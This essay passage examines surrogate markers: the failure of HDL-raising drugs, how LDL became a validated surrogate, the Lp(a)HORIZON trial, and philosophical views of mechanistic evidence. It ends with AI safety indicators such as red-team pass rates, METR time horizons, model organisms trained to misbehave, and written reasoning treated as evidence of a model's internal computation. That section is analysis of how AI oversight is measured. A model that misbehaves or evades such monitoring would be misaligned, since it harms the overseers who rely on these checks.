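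Merck's anacetrapib had the largest and longest trial, with a median follow-up of 4.1 years, and was the only one of these drugs that clearly prevented coronary events. *Hyperalphalipoproteinemia and Beyond* wrongly groups it with the drugs that failed to affect cardiovascular risk, though its benefit was modest. It raised HDL by 43 mg/dL. If the link between HDL and coronary events in the old population figures had been causal, that rise would have prevented more than half of coronary events, but the drug prevented 9 percent.

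The fall in other blood fats predicts the result much better. Anacetrapib lowered non-HDL cholesterol (the cholesterol in LDL and related particles) by 17 mg/dL. In statin trials, a reduction of that size prevents about a tenth of events, so the rise in HDL explains little or none of the benefit. Merck decided not to apply for approval. The drug also accumulates in body fat and stays there for years, which is a drawback in a medicine that millions of people might take.

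### Niacin and infused HDL protein

Niacin, a form of vitamin B3, raises HDL without involving CETP. Doctors had used it since the 1950s, and in 1975 a large American trial found that it reduced non-fatal heart attacks. But niacin also lowers LDL and triglycerides, and hardly any patients in the 1970s took other effective drugs for cholesterol.

AIM-HIGH tried to isolate niacin's effect on HDL. All the patients took a statin, and doctors adjusted their treatment to keep LDL in the same range in both groups. The comparison group received a little niacin so that the flushing it causes would not reveal who was on the full dose. The trial stopped early for lack of benefit, but it was a weak test because the groups' HDL differed by only about 4 mg/dL after two years. One would expect a difference that small to reduce events by perhaps 8 percent, and the trial's confidence interval easily includes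 that reduction.

HPS2-THRIVE was more than seven times as large. It tested niacin combined with laropiprant, a drug that reduces flushing. The combination lowered LDL by 10 mg/dL and raised HDL by 6 mg/dL, but it did not significantly reduce major vascular events. It also caused new cases of diabetes, worsened existing diabetes, and increased infections and bleeding. Laropiprant may have caused some of this harm, so the trial does not prove that niacin alone has no value. Still, most doctors stopped adding niacin to statins because of the results.

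By then many supporters of the hypothesis had revised it, arguing that the important thing was how well HDL removed cholesterol from cells, and that the amount of cholesterol in HDL was a poor measure of this. The criticism was fair, and one way to act on it was to give patients working HDL protein directly. A 2003 trial, which 47 patients completed, had reported that five weekly infusions of a variant of apolipoprotein A-I shrank coronary plaques. A later trial of a similar product in about 120 patients found no such effect.

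AEGIS-II tested the revised hypothesis by counting heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Patients who had just had a heart attack received four weekly infusions of either CSL112, which is apolipoprotein A-I from donated plasma, or a placebo. In an earlier trial, the same dose had more than doubled how much cholesterol patients' blood could remove from cells in the laboratory. After 90 days, 439 patients on CSL112 and 472 on placebo had had a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval includes a risk reduction of up to 19 percent, and four infusions may be too few to change plaques that took decades to form. The result is disappointing for the revised hypothesis, but less damaging than dalcetrapib's was for the original.

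### HDL as a trial-level surrogate

In the table, the size of the rise in HDL does not predict the effect on patients. Evacetrapib raised HDL the most but did not benefit patients. Briel and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2009, before the results of most of these trials were published. They combined 108 randomized trials of many treatments, with about 300,000 participants, and found no link between larger increases in HDL and fewer coronary events or deaths after adjusting for changes in LDL. HDL cholesterol is a good prognostic marker and has some individual-level surrogacy, but it has almost no trial-level surrogacy.

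ILLUMINATE alone could not support this broader conclusion, because a single drug might have caused harm through a separate pathway that hid a real benefit from raising HDL. For the hypothesis to hold across all the trials, a CETP inhibitor that leaves LDL unchanged, stronger ones that lower it, and niacin would each have to cause a separate harm of about the right size to cancel the benefit. That is possible, but there is no good reason to believe it.

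The trials don't completely rule out that HDL protects people. The adults in them mostly had advanced artery disease and were already taking statins, and the trials lasted a few years at most. Perhaps high HDL protects people only over a lifetime, or only before plaques form.

### The genetic test

Researchers can examine that possibility through Mendelian randomization, which uses inherited variants because people carry them from conception and receive them more or less at random. In *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (2012), Voight and colleagues looked for variants that raise HDL without changing LDL or triglycerides. This excluded variants in the CETP gene, which also change LDL or triglycerides.

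Voight and colleagues found a variant in the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. About 2.6 percent of people carry it, and their HDL cholesterol is about 5.5 mg/dL higher than other people's. Based on the usual relationship between HDL and heart attacks, the researchers calculated that carriers should have 13 percent lower odds of a heart attack. They then compared 20,913 people who had had a heart attack with 95,407 who had not. The odds ratio for carriers was 0.99, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.11.

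A single variant might have a hidden harmful effect of its own, so they also combined 14 common variants that affect HDL into a score. If HDL were as protective as population studies implied, a one-standard-deviation increase in HDL due to these variants should have lowered the odds of a heart attack by 38 percent. The estimated reduction was 7 percent, with a confidence interval from 32 percent lower odds to 26 percent higher. To check the method, they built a similar score for LDL, which predicted heart attacks at least as strongly as expected.

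These results are strong evidence against the large benefit that had justified the drugs, but they cannot exclude a small one. The odds ratio expected for the single variant, 0.87, is only just outside the confidence interval, and the interval for the score includes reductions in risk that doctors would welcome. Still, the genetic study and the trials agree, even though they have different weaknesses. Inherited variants act for life and carry no drug side effects, while the trials did not depend on assumptions about what a gene does.

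High HDL cholesterol can even be a bad sign. A rarer genetic variant disables the receptor through which the liver takes cholesterol from HDL. In 2016, Zanoni and colleagues reported that carriers had high HDL cholesterol and a higher risk of coronary disease. Their levels were high because their HDL could not deliver its cholesterol to the liver, a possibility that a simple blood test cannot rule out.

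### Obicetrapib

One CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, has now reached patients, and its developer no longer relies on HDL. Amgen bought the drug in 2015 and dropped it two years later, as European Biotechnology's *CHMP backs first CETP inhibitor after two decades of failure* recounts. An investment fund bought it back in 2020 and built a Dutch company, NewAmsterdam Pharma, around it. The company's *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025) attributes the protection people get from low CETP activity to lower LDL, not higher HDL, which is nearly the opposite of the view on which Pfizer developed torcetrapib.

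Obicetrapib raises HDL cholesterol as much as any drug in the series. It rose by 140 percent across two trials with a combined 2,884 patients, according to ConsultantLive's *Obicetrapib's Lipid-Lowering Effect Improves Cardiovascular Event Risk*. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2025) reported that in BROADWAY, the larger trial, LDL cholesterol was 33 percent lower than on placebo after 12 weeks and 24 percent lower after a year. The drug also reduced lipoprotein(a), an LDL-like particle, by about a third.

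NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) reports early data from a pooled analysis of these two trials, in which cardiovascular events were 23 percent less common on obicetrapib than on placebo. Falls in LDL and lipoprotein(a) together accounted for 84.5 percent of the benefit. According to ConsultantLive, 123 patients in the two trials had an event. With so few, and two patients on the drug for every one on placebo, the 95 percent interval for a 23 percent reduction would run from roughly 46 percent fewer events to 11 percent more. The 84.5 percent figure is a version of Freedman's proportion explained and has the same defect, since it divides up an effect that may not exist.

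European regulators nevertheless approved obicetrapib in September 2026, the first approval of a CETP inhibitor anywhere. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation)* (2026) lists its benefit as lowering LDL cholesterol. It also lists high blood pressure among the most common side effects, which deserves attention because torcetrapib raised blood pressure. The summary does not report how much more common high blood pressure was than on placebo.

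PREVAIL, the trial that will count heart attacks and deaths, has enrolled more than 9,500 patients and had not reported by early December 2026. The company planned an interim analysis for the last quarter of the year and expected the result in early 2027. If the trial continues after that, it should finish by the end of 2027, according to Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Sets PREVAIL Interim Analysis for Q4 2026*. The European approval requires the company to submit the final results, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026). Until then, doctors who prescribe obicetrapib are relying on LDL as a surrogate. In one earlier trial of a drug in this class, a 25 percent fall in LDL came with more deaths. In another, a 31 percent fall came with no fewer heart attacks. In a third, longer trial,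 a smaller fall in non-HDL cholesterol came with a modest benefit.

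## LDL, lipoprotein(a) and the worth of mechanism evidence, to November 2026

Doctors who prescribe obicetrapib to lower LDL cholesterol have better reason to trust their surrogate than Pfizer had to trust HDL. Many drugs that lower LDL have prevented heart attacks, and larger reductions have generally brought larger benefits. Lipoprotein(a), a particle similar to LDL, seemed likely to be the next such target until a large trial reported its results in November 2026.

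### How LDL earned its place

The biological case that LDL causes heart disease was strong by the 1970s. Michael Brown and Joseph Goldstein showed that liver cells use a receptor to remove LDL from the blood, and that some people inherit defective copies of the receptor's gene. Children with two defective copies have extremely high LDL and can have heart attacks before they are twenty.

Many doctors still doubted that lowering LDL would help ordinary patients. In 1984 a trial in 3,806 American men found that cholestyramine reduced heart attacks and coronary deaths by 19 percent but hardly changed total deaths, with 68 on the drug and 71 on placebo. The Scandinavian trial 4S largely ended the argument in 1994. Among its 4,444 patients with heart disease, 182 died on simvastatin and 256 on placebo.

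The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration (2010) combined 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants. Each fall of 38.7 mg/dL (1 millimole per litre) in LDL cholesterol reduced major vascular events (heart attacks, coronary deaths, strokes and procedures to reopen arteries) by 22 percent. A second fall of the same size removes 22 percent of the remaining risk, for a total reduction of 39 percent.

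The table compares this rule with the results of six trials, each of a different treatment. The trials defined their main outcomes differently, so only a rough match is possible.

| Treatment (trial, year published) | How it lowers LDL | LDL difference, mg/dL | Typical follow-up, years | Predicted fall in events | Observed fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholestyramine (LRC-CPPT, 1984) | Traps bile acids in the gut | about 26 | 7.4 | 15% | 19% |
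| Bowel surgery (POSCH, 1990) | Stops the body reabsorbing bile acids | 63 | 9.7 | 33% | 35% |
| Simvastatin (4S, 1994) | Blocks cholesterol production | about 68 | 5.4 | 35% | 34% |
| Ezetimibe (IMPROVE-IT, 2015) | Blocks cholesterol absorption | 16 | 6 | 10% | 6% |
| Evolocumab (FOURIER, 2017) | Protects LDL receptors | 56 | 2.2 | 30% | 15% |
| Bempedoic acid (CLEAR Outcomes, 2023) | Blocks an earlier step in cholesterol production | 29 | 3.4 | 17% | 13% |

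The 4S result helped to produce the rule, so its close match to the rule is only weak evidence for it, but the other five trials did not test statins against placebo. Evolocumab's benefit was well below what the rule predicted, probably because that trial was so short. The drug reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 16 percent in the first year and by 25 percent after that. A longer trial, reported in *Evolocumab in Patients without a Previous Myocardial Infarction or Stroke*, followed 12,257 people for a median of 4.6 years. Of those on evolocumab, 336 had a heart attack or an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery) or died of coronary disease, compared with 443 on placebo, for a hazard ratio of 0.75 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 0.86).

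Each of these treatments would have different side effects and different ways of affecting heart attacks that bypass LDL. It would be a strange coincidence if they all prevented heart attacks for unrelated reasons and in rough proportion to the fall in LDL. This relationship across trials is called trial-level surrogacy, which HDL never had.

All of the treatments, though, ultimately work by leaving liver cells with more LDL receptors, which pull more LDL particles out of the blood. Evacetrapib lowers LDL cholesterol differently and did not follow the rule, and other such drugs may not either. Hormone therapy is another exception. In a 2002 Women's Health Initiative trial of 16,608 postmenopausal women, oestrogen and progestin lowered LDL by about 13 percent, but coronary events were 29 percent more common on the hormones than on placebo. LDL is therefore a validated surrogate for drugs that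 act through the receptor and have few other effects.

### The approval of enlicitide

In July 2026 the FDA approved Merck's enlicitide, a daily pill, before any trial had shown that it prevents heart attacks. The pill lowered LDL cholesterol by about 56 and 59 percent in two placebo-controlled trials with 3,207 adults in total (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*).

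Enlicitide blocks PCSK9, a protein that causes liver cells to destroy their LDL receptors. Evolocumab blocks the same protein, but it is an antibody that patients have to inject. Kausik Ray, a professor of public health at Imperial College London who has led several cholesterol trials, defended the use of enlicitide in an interview with Campbell. He argued that lowering LDL by five pathways had reduced cardiovascular events, that the antibodies had done so by blocking PCSK9, and that enlicitide interferes with the same interaction between PCSK9 and the LDL receptor. He therefore expects enlicitide to reduce cardiovascular events by 22 percent for each 38 mg/dL that it lowers LDL.

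ACC's *CORALreef Lipids* (2026) describes the larger trial, which had 2,909 participants with an average LDL of 96 mg/dL. A 56 percent cut would be about 54 mg/dL, for which Ray's rule predicts 30 percent fewer events if patients keep taking the drug for several years.

This argument from mechanism has few steps, and trials in patients have tested nearly all of them. The remaining risk is that enlicitide does something harmful that the antibodies do not. In the larger trial, which lasted 52 weeks, 1,935 people received the drug. If enlicitide were as dangerous as torcetrapib, and the patients' underlying risk were the same as in ILLUMINATE, about 16 of them would have died in a year instead of 10, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Merck is running a much larger trial to count heart attacks and deaths.

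Two large trials of inclisiran, which stops liver cells from making PCSK9, should report sooner, and Ray expects both results in 2027. The trials will test whether the rule for LDL extends to another new kind of drug. Szarek, Lesogor and colleagues describe the design of one trial and note that nobody has formally tested the drug's effect on cardiovascular events, although doctors have prescribed it for years.

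### Mendelian randomization

PCSK9 became a drug target because of a genetic discovery. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen and colleagues reported on 3,363 Black Americans, of whom 85 had a variant that disabled one copy of the PCSK9 gene. The carriers' LDL was 28 percent lower than the other participants'. Over 15 years, one of the 85 carriers developed coronary heart disease, compared with almost 10 percent of the rest.

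Mendelian randomization, the method that Voight and colleagues used to test HDL, turns such comparisons into an estimate of what a marker does. It works because parents pass on one of their two copies of each gene by chance. Researchers first measure how much the variant changes the marker, and then how much it changes the risk of disease:

effect of the marker on risk = (variant's effect on risk) ÷ (variant's effect on the marker)

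Risk here is on a logarithmic scale, so equal changes in the marker multiply the odds by the same factor. If carriers of a variant have LDL 15 mg/dL lower than other people and 20 percent lower odds of a heart attack, a difference of 30 mg/dL should multiply the odds by 0.8 twice, giving 0.64, or 36 percent lower odds.

The calculation is valid only under three assumptions. First, the variant must change the marker, which is easy to check. Second, the variant must be unrelated to other causes of the disease. This can fail if the variant is more common in a population that also smokes more or eats differently, so researchers compare people of similar ancestry or, better, siblings. Third, the variant must affect the disease only through the marker, with no bypass pathway, and researchers often can't prove this.

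Genetic evidence is stronger than a causal story alone because it includes observed heart attacks. Researchers don't need to know every step between the marker and the disease. Illness cannot change the genes a person was born with, so researchers are less likely to mistake an effect of disease for a cause. Genetic evidence can also contradict a popular theory, as it did when variants that raise HDL were found not to protect people from heart attacks.

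An inherited variant usually changes a marker slightly for a whole lifetime, while a drug may change it greatly from the age of 60. For LDL, Brian Ference and colleagues (2012) estimated that a lifelong difference of 38.7 mg/dL lowers the risk of coronary disease by about 55 percent, compared with the 22 percent that statins achieve within a few years. The genetic evidence correctly indicated that LDL drugs would work, but an estimate of their benefit taken directly from it would have been far too high.

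### The case for lowering lipoprotein(a)

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is an LDL-like particle with an extra protein, apolipoprotein(a). CNN's *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors* (2026) reports that Lp(a) is thought to promote clotting and inflammation in the arteries. People with the highest levels are two to four times as likely to have a heart attack as people with the lowest. About one person in five has a raised level, and diet and exercise barely change it.

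The genetic evidence on Lp(a) was unusually clean. According to epocrates' *First major trial of Lp(a) lowering fails to cut CV events* (2026), genes determine about 90 percent of the differences in people's Lp(a) levels. Most of this comes from the single gene that codes for apolipoprotein(a), so its variants have few obvious ways to affect the heart except through Lp(a). In 2009 Pia Kamstrup and colleagues estimated from Danish data that a genetic doubling of Lp(a) levels raised the risk of a heart attack by 22 percent.

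Lp(a) also seemed to matter in patients already taking statins. Peter Willeit and colleagues (2018) pooled data from 29,069 participants in seven statin trials. Among people on a statin, those with Lp(a) of at least 50 mg/dL had about 40 percent more cardiovascular events than those below 15 mg/dL. Lp(a) was therefore a good prognostic marker in treated patients, but statins do not lower it, so these trials could not show what lowering it would do.

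One earlier result could have been a warning. In 2017 Stephen Zewinger and colleagues found that neither Lp(a) levels nor the gene variants predicted death among about 3,300 German patients referred for coronary artery imaging, most of whom had coronary disease. But comparing people who already have heart disease could hide a real effect of Lp(a), because those with low levels probably have something else wrong with them, such as diabetes or a history of heavy smoking.

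### Lp(a)HORIZON

Novartis's pelacarsen is a short strand of modified genetic material that stops liver cells from making apolipoprotein(a). Lp(a)HORIZON tested pelacarsen and was the first large trial of whether lowering Lp(a) with a drug designed for that purpose prevents heart attacks and strokes. Leslie Cho, Stephen Nicholls and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 7 November 2026, and Steven Nissen, the senior author, presented them the same day at the American Heart Association's annual meeting.

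*Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events* (Campbell, 2026) gives the journal's figures. The investigators randomized 8,350 people in 42 countries and analysed 8,322 of them. All had a history of heart attack, ischaemic stroke or symptoms from narrowed arteries in the limbs, and had Lp(a) of at least 70 mg/dL. Participants received a monthly injection of pelacarsen or placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

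After a year, Lp(a) had fallen by 78.4 percent on pelacarsen and 3.2 percent on placebo. The main outcome was cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack, non-fatal ischaemic stroke or an urgent procedure to reopen a coronary artery. Over a median of 4.7 years, 511 of the 4,157 patients on pelacarsen (12.3 percent) had such an event, compared with 503 of the 4,165 on placebo (12.1 percent). The hazard ratio was 1.02 (95 percent confidence interval 0.90 to 1.15).

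Pelacarsen showed no benefit in the trial, but unlike encainide, flecainide and torcetrapib, it also showed no sign of increasing deaths. Of the patients on pelacarsen, 5.7 percent died, compared with 5.9 percent on placebo. Serious adverse events were slightly less common on the drug. Its side effects were mostly flu-like symptoms and reactions at the injection site. Nineteen patients on pelacarsen and none on placebo had anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, but none died of it.

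Nissen told CNN that cardiologists had "uniformly expected" a favourable result and that the trial "wasn't a near miss". Novartis has abandoned the drug.

The confidence interval allows for a reduction in events of up to 10 percent, so a small benefit is possible, but forecasts had been for a larger one. Stephen Burgess and colleagues (2018) compared genetic variants that affect Lp(a) with variants that affect LDL, and calculated that Lp(a) would have to fall by about 100 mg/dL to give the same benefit as a 38.7 mg/dL fall in LDL. After a year, median Lp(a) in the trial was 64 nanomoles per litre (nmol/L) on pelacarsen and 233 on placebo. Converting the units is inexact because the particles vary in weight, but the difference is roughly 70 to 80 mg/dL. That should have reduced events by about 16 to 18 percent.

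epocrates reports another forecast, an estimate from population data that lowering lipoprotein(a) by 50 mg/dL for five years would reduce events by 20 percent in people with existing disease. The fall needed for that reduction might be anywhere from 27 to 138 mg/dL. By the central estimate, pelacarsen should have prevented more than a quarter of events. Even if a fall of 138 mg/dL were needed, it should have prevented about 11 percent, which is just outside the trial's confidence interval.

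### Why pelacarsen may have failed

Many cardiologists think the treatment came too late. Almudena Castro, the president-elect of the Spanish Society of Cardiology, said in SMC España's *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026) that being born with high Lp(a) is very different from lowering it at 60, when plaques have formed and the arteries are damaged. The trial's investigators also suggested that a few years of treatment might not bring the benefit of lifelong low Lp(a).

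Timing may explain the result, but only with an extra assumption. Burgess and colleagues had already allowed for the difference between a lifetime and a few years by assuming that late treatment would achieve the same fraction of the lifelong benefit for Lp(a) as for LDL. LDL drugs work in people with advanced disease, so damage from Lp(a) would have to be harder to stop than damage from LDL, even though the particles are so similar. Ray accepts something like this. He told Campbell that Lp(a) still seems to be a cause of heart disease but clearly does not behave like LDL, and that it may affect how stable plaques are more than how large they grow.

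Roger Blumenthal of Johns Hopkins University, among others, told NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026) that patients may need longer treatment. The benefits of LDL drugs grow with time, but they usually begin to appear within the first year or two, and after 4.7 years there was no trend in favour of pelacarsen. Missed treatment would also have diluted any benefit, since 35 percent of patients stopped pelacarsen early, compared with 18 percent on placebo. Even if all those patients had stopped on the first day, the forecast by Burgess and colleagues would still imply about 11 percent fewer events. The uncertainty in the forecast is larger than the gap between 11 and 10 percent, so missed treatment could explain part of the lack of benefit, though probably not all.

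The patients were also very well treated, with a median LDL of 65 mg/dL and 78 percent on a high-intensity statin. Perhaps Lp(a) does most of its damage when LDL or blood pressure is high. If so, it would make sense to treat people whose other risks are poorly controlled, but they could take cheaper drugs instead. But one in eight patients on placebo still had an event, so there were plenty of events for pelacarsen to prevent.

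The evidence is against the possibility, raised by David Maron of Stanford University, that the trial should have required higher Lp(a) levels. Among patients who began with at least 90 mg/dL, the hazard ratio was 1.00 (0.87 to 1.15). Half of all patients had levels above 236 nmol/L, which is more than the 200 nmol/L that Amgen requires for its trial of a similar drug.

Pelacarsen might have had a harmful effect, unrelated to Lp(a), that cancelled the benefit of lowering it. Some people once proposed the same explanation for the HDL drugs. Nobody can rule this out with only one drug tested, but the harm would have to match the benefit almost exactly.

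NPR also raises the possibility that high Lp(a) is a marker for something else and does not cause heart attacks. That seems unlikely, because variants in the gene for apolipoprotein(a) would then have to cause heart disease without involving the particle. It seems more likely that Lp(a) helps to start the disease but matters much less once a patient has it. Lp(a) would then be a cause of heart disease but still a bad surrogate in the patients Novartis studied. The German study from 2017 would also make more sense.

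### The trials still running

Amgen and Eli Lilly are testing drugs that lower Lp(a) further. According to Campbell, olpasiran and lepodisiran, which also stop liver cells from making the extra protein, reduced Lp(a) by more than 90 percent in earlier trials. Lilly's muvalaplin, a pill that instead prevents that protein from attaching to the LDL-like particle, reduced Lp(a) by about 85 percent.

Amgen's main trial of olpasiran should finish in 2028. Its patients have had a heart attack or a procedure to reopen a coronary artery, so they are similar to those in Lp(a)HORIZON. If olpasiran works, pelacarsen probably failed because of something about the drug itself or because too many patients stopped taking it. Olpasiran's larger reduction in Lp(a) is a less likely explanation. A typical patient starting at 236 nmol/L would fall to 52 with a 78 percent reduction and to 24 with a 90 percent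 reduction, and it would be odd if nearly all the benefit came from the last 28 nmol/L.

If olpasiran fails too, attention will turn to trials in people who have not yet had a heart attack or stroke. epocrates reports that Amgen has opened a trial in such people, and that Lilly's lepodisiran trial, due in 2029, includes some of them. The muvalaplin trial also includes people with and without a previous event. Blaha (2026), in *What's on the HORIZON with Lp(a)*, lists 10,450 patients and an expected end in 2031 for that trial. A benefit only in people without a previous event would support the view that treatment has to begin early.

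Failure in every group would make Lp(a) a poor target for any drug started in middle age, but it wouldn't refute the idea that a low level from birth protects people. No company will run a 50-year trial, so that idea will continue to depend on genetic evidence.

### Howick's conditions and the Russo-Williamson thesis

Philosophers were arguing about the worth of evidence like this well before the trial. In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning in Health Care Decision Making* (2011), Jeremy Howick, one of the critics who later wrote about the arrhythmia drugs, argued that good controlled trials can establish that a treatment works without explaining how. Mechanistic reasoning can also count as evidence, he argued, but only if it meets two conditions. The known mechanism must have no important gaps between the treatment and the outcome that patients care about.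 The reasoning must also allow for the fact that mechanisms are complex and work only some of the time.

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson had made a stronger claim for mechanisms in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007). They argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires both statistical evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism that links them. Each kind of evidence is supposed to make up for the weaknesses of the other. Philosophers now call this the Russo-Williamson thesis.

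A 2001 trial by Leonard Leibovici illustrates the danger of relying on statistics without a mechanism. Leibovici took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections, divided them at random, and had someone pray for one group four to ten years after the patients had left hospital. That group had had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays. Almost nobody concluded that prayer works backwards in time, because no plausible mechanism could produce that effect.

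Critics of the thesis cite treatments that doctors were right to accept before anyone could explain them. Aspirin had relieved pain for more than 70 years when John Vane showed in 1971 how it worked. Both sides cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime in May 1847. Deaths among the mothers fell from 18 percent in April to about 2 percent in June. Many colleagues rejected his conclusion, partly because they had no accepted theory of how dirty hands could spread the disease. Supporters of the thesis think the case shows how medicine actually reaches agreement, while critics point out that mothers died because doctors demanded a mechanism.

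In 2011 Phyllis Illari, who is sympathetic to the thesis, offered a weaker reading in which scientists need evidence that some mechanism exists but don't have to know its details, and the evidence may come from any kind of study. This reading can account for aspirin and Semmelweis, since a large and repeated effect in a fair comparison is a good reason to think that something connects the treatment to the result. It also removes much of the disagreement, because if a good enough trial can supply both kinds of evidence, a supporter of the thesis and a follower of Howick will usually accept the same treatments.

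### How the two views handle HDL, LDL and lipoprotein(a)

Howick's conditions lead to the right answer on HDL, because biochemists knew before ILLUMINATE began that CETP carries some cholesterol towards the liver, which left an obvious gap in the account of how blocking it would protect the arteries. The Russo-Williamson thesis gives a less clear answer. HDL predicted heart disease in study after study, and reverse cholesterol transport was a respectable mechanism, so the evidence could have met both of the thesis's requirements if they were read generously. A stricter reading would have rejected the statistics because they did not show that raising HDL made a difference. The thesis is therefore useful here only to someone who already knows how strictly to apply it.

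A follower of Howick can rightly say that trials established the case for LDL for statins, but doctors needed some knowledge of mechanism to extend the result to enlicitide. A trial of evolocumab is relevant to enlicitide only because both drugs block PCSK9. This is the best case for Russo and Williamson, since the statistics and the mechanism support each other and neither would be enough alone. Howick's conditions also allow this use of mechanism, because the chain of reasoning is short and researchers have tested almost all of it in patients.

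Lp(a) is the hardest case for both views. The claim that high Lp(a) causes heart disease had statistical support from genetics and a plausible mechanism, and it may well be true. Whether lowering Lp(a) helps people who already have heart disease is a separate question, and there was no direct statistical evidence about it until November 2026. Russo and Williamson can therefore say that their thesis never justified endorsing pelacarsen. That reply is fair, but it means that doctors following the thesis could only wait for the trial.

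Howick's first condition is hard to apply in advance. In hindsight, the account of Lp(a) was incomplete, because it left out whatever makes lowering the particle ineffective in these patients. Before the results, hardly any cardiologist could have said what was missing.

A more practical test is whether the reasoning has already correctly predicted the effects of similar interventions. The rule from statin trials predicted the results of several other LDL treatments fairly well. No earlier trial of a comparable drug had tested the forecasts for Lp(a), and the results of the first one contradicted them.

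Genetic evidence has a mixed record on this test. Schwitzer (2026), in *What we can learn from “slam dunk” trials that failed*, quotes a STAT News argument that genetics was supposed to improve the odds of success but had done "anything but". The article's other example was a Novo Nordisk drug aimed at IL-6, an inflammatory protein with genetic links to heart disease, which showed no benefit in results presented at the same meeting. Two failures are too few to support that verdict. Eric Minikel and colleagues (2024) compared thousands of drug programmes and found that those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from first human trials to approval. But only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, so roughly three in four would fail even with genetic support. Some approvals also rested on surrogates, so some of the approved drugs may not have helped patients.

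## AI indicators that rest on a mechanism argument

Heart attacks are common enough to count, so cardiologists could find out that pelacarsen did not help their patients. Nobody can check an AI indicator that way if the event it warns of has never happened, but developers and regulators already use such indicators to make decisions.

### Indicators that developers and regulators use

The AI company Anthropic has a threshold in its safety policy for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if AI's contribution plausibly explains the speed-up. The threshold rests on the argument that AI that speeds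 up AI research could produce dangerous systems before developers or governments know how to control them. This is plausible, but no catastrophe has ever happened this way.

Other indicators measure how a model behaves. In a red-team test, people or programs try to make a model give harmful answers, and the developer counts how often they succeed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that regulators have begun to treat such tests as their main evidence. Relying on these tests assumes that fewer harmful answers in the test mean fewer in ordinary use, and therefore less harm to people. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that 79 percent reduced safety to a pass or fail rate and ignored how severe the failures were. Such a benchmark could give the same score to a model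 that insults one user in a hundred and a model that tells one in a hundred how to make nerve gas.

The Surrogate Science Project, which promotes the study of surrogates in all fields, gives two examples of surrogacy problems in AI safety research. Researchers test safety methods on "model organisms", models they have trained to misbehave, and infer how well the methods would work on a model that misbehaves without such training. They also treat a model's written reasoning as evidence of what it is computing internally.

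None of these indicators measures the effects that follow when people use an AI system. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls these second-order effects and distinguishes them from the first-order effects that benchmarks measure, such as whether an answer is accurate or toxic. A catastrophe would be a second-order effect.

### From longer software tasks to faster AI research

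Many people read a rise in METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can finish half the time, as a sign that AI will speed up AI research, and some fear that the research will then move too fast for anyone to control. Their reasoning has six steps:

1. Models complete longer and longer tasks in METR's tests.
2. They can therefore do tasks of similar length in a company's real work.
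3. Researchers who use the newer models therefore finish their work sooner.
4. The company therefore finds better ways to build AI at a faster rate.
5. Its models therefore improve faster.
6. Dangerous capabilities therefore arrive before people are ready for them, and a catastrophe follows.

METR has observed step 1 repeatedly. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the time horizon had been doubling every four months and that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. In the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

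The trend is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a human. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so an estimated horizon of 10 hours might really be 4 hours or 23.

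Equal multiples of a time horizon don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks which take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

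Step 2 has much weaker support. METR can score most of its tasks automatically, while a lot of real work has no clear right answer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Models clearly do useful work inside these companies, but METR's horizon seems to greatly overstate how long they can do that work without failing.

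A small randomized experiment bears on step 3. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had eight working hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because METR assigned the models at random, the result can't be due to more skilled participants choosing the better model. But the pilot covered only one task, which had an obvious measure of success. METR also randomized the model and not the horizon, just as cardiologists randomized the drug and not the extra heartbeats, so another difference between the models may explain the speed-up.

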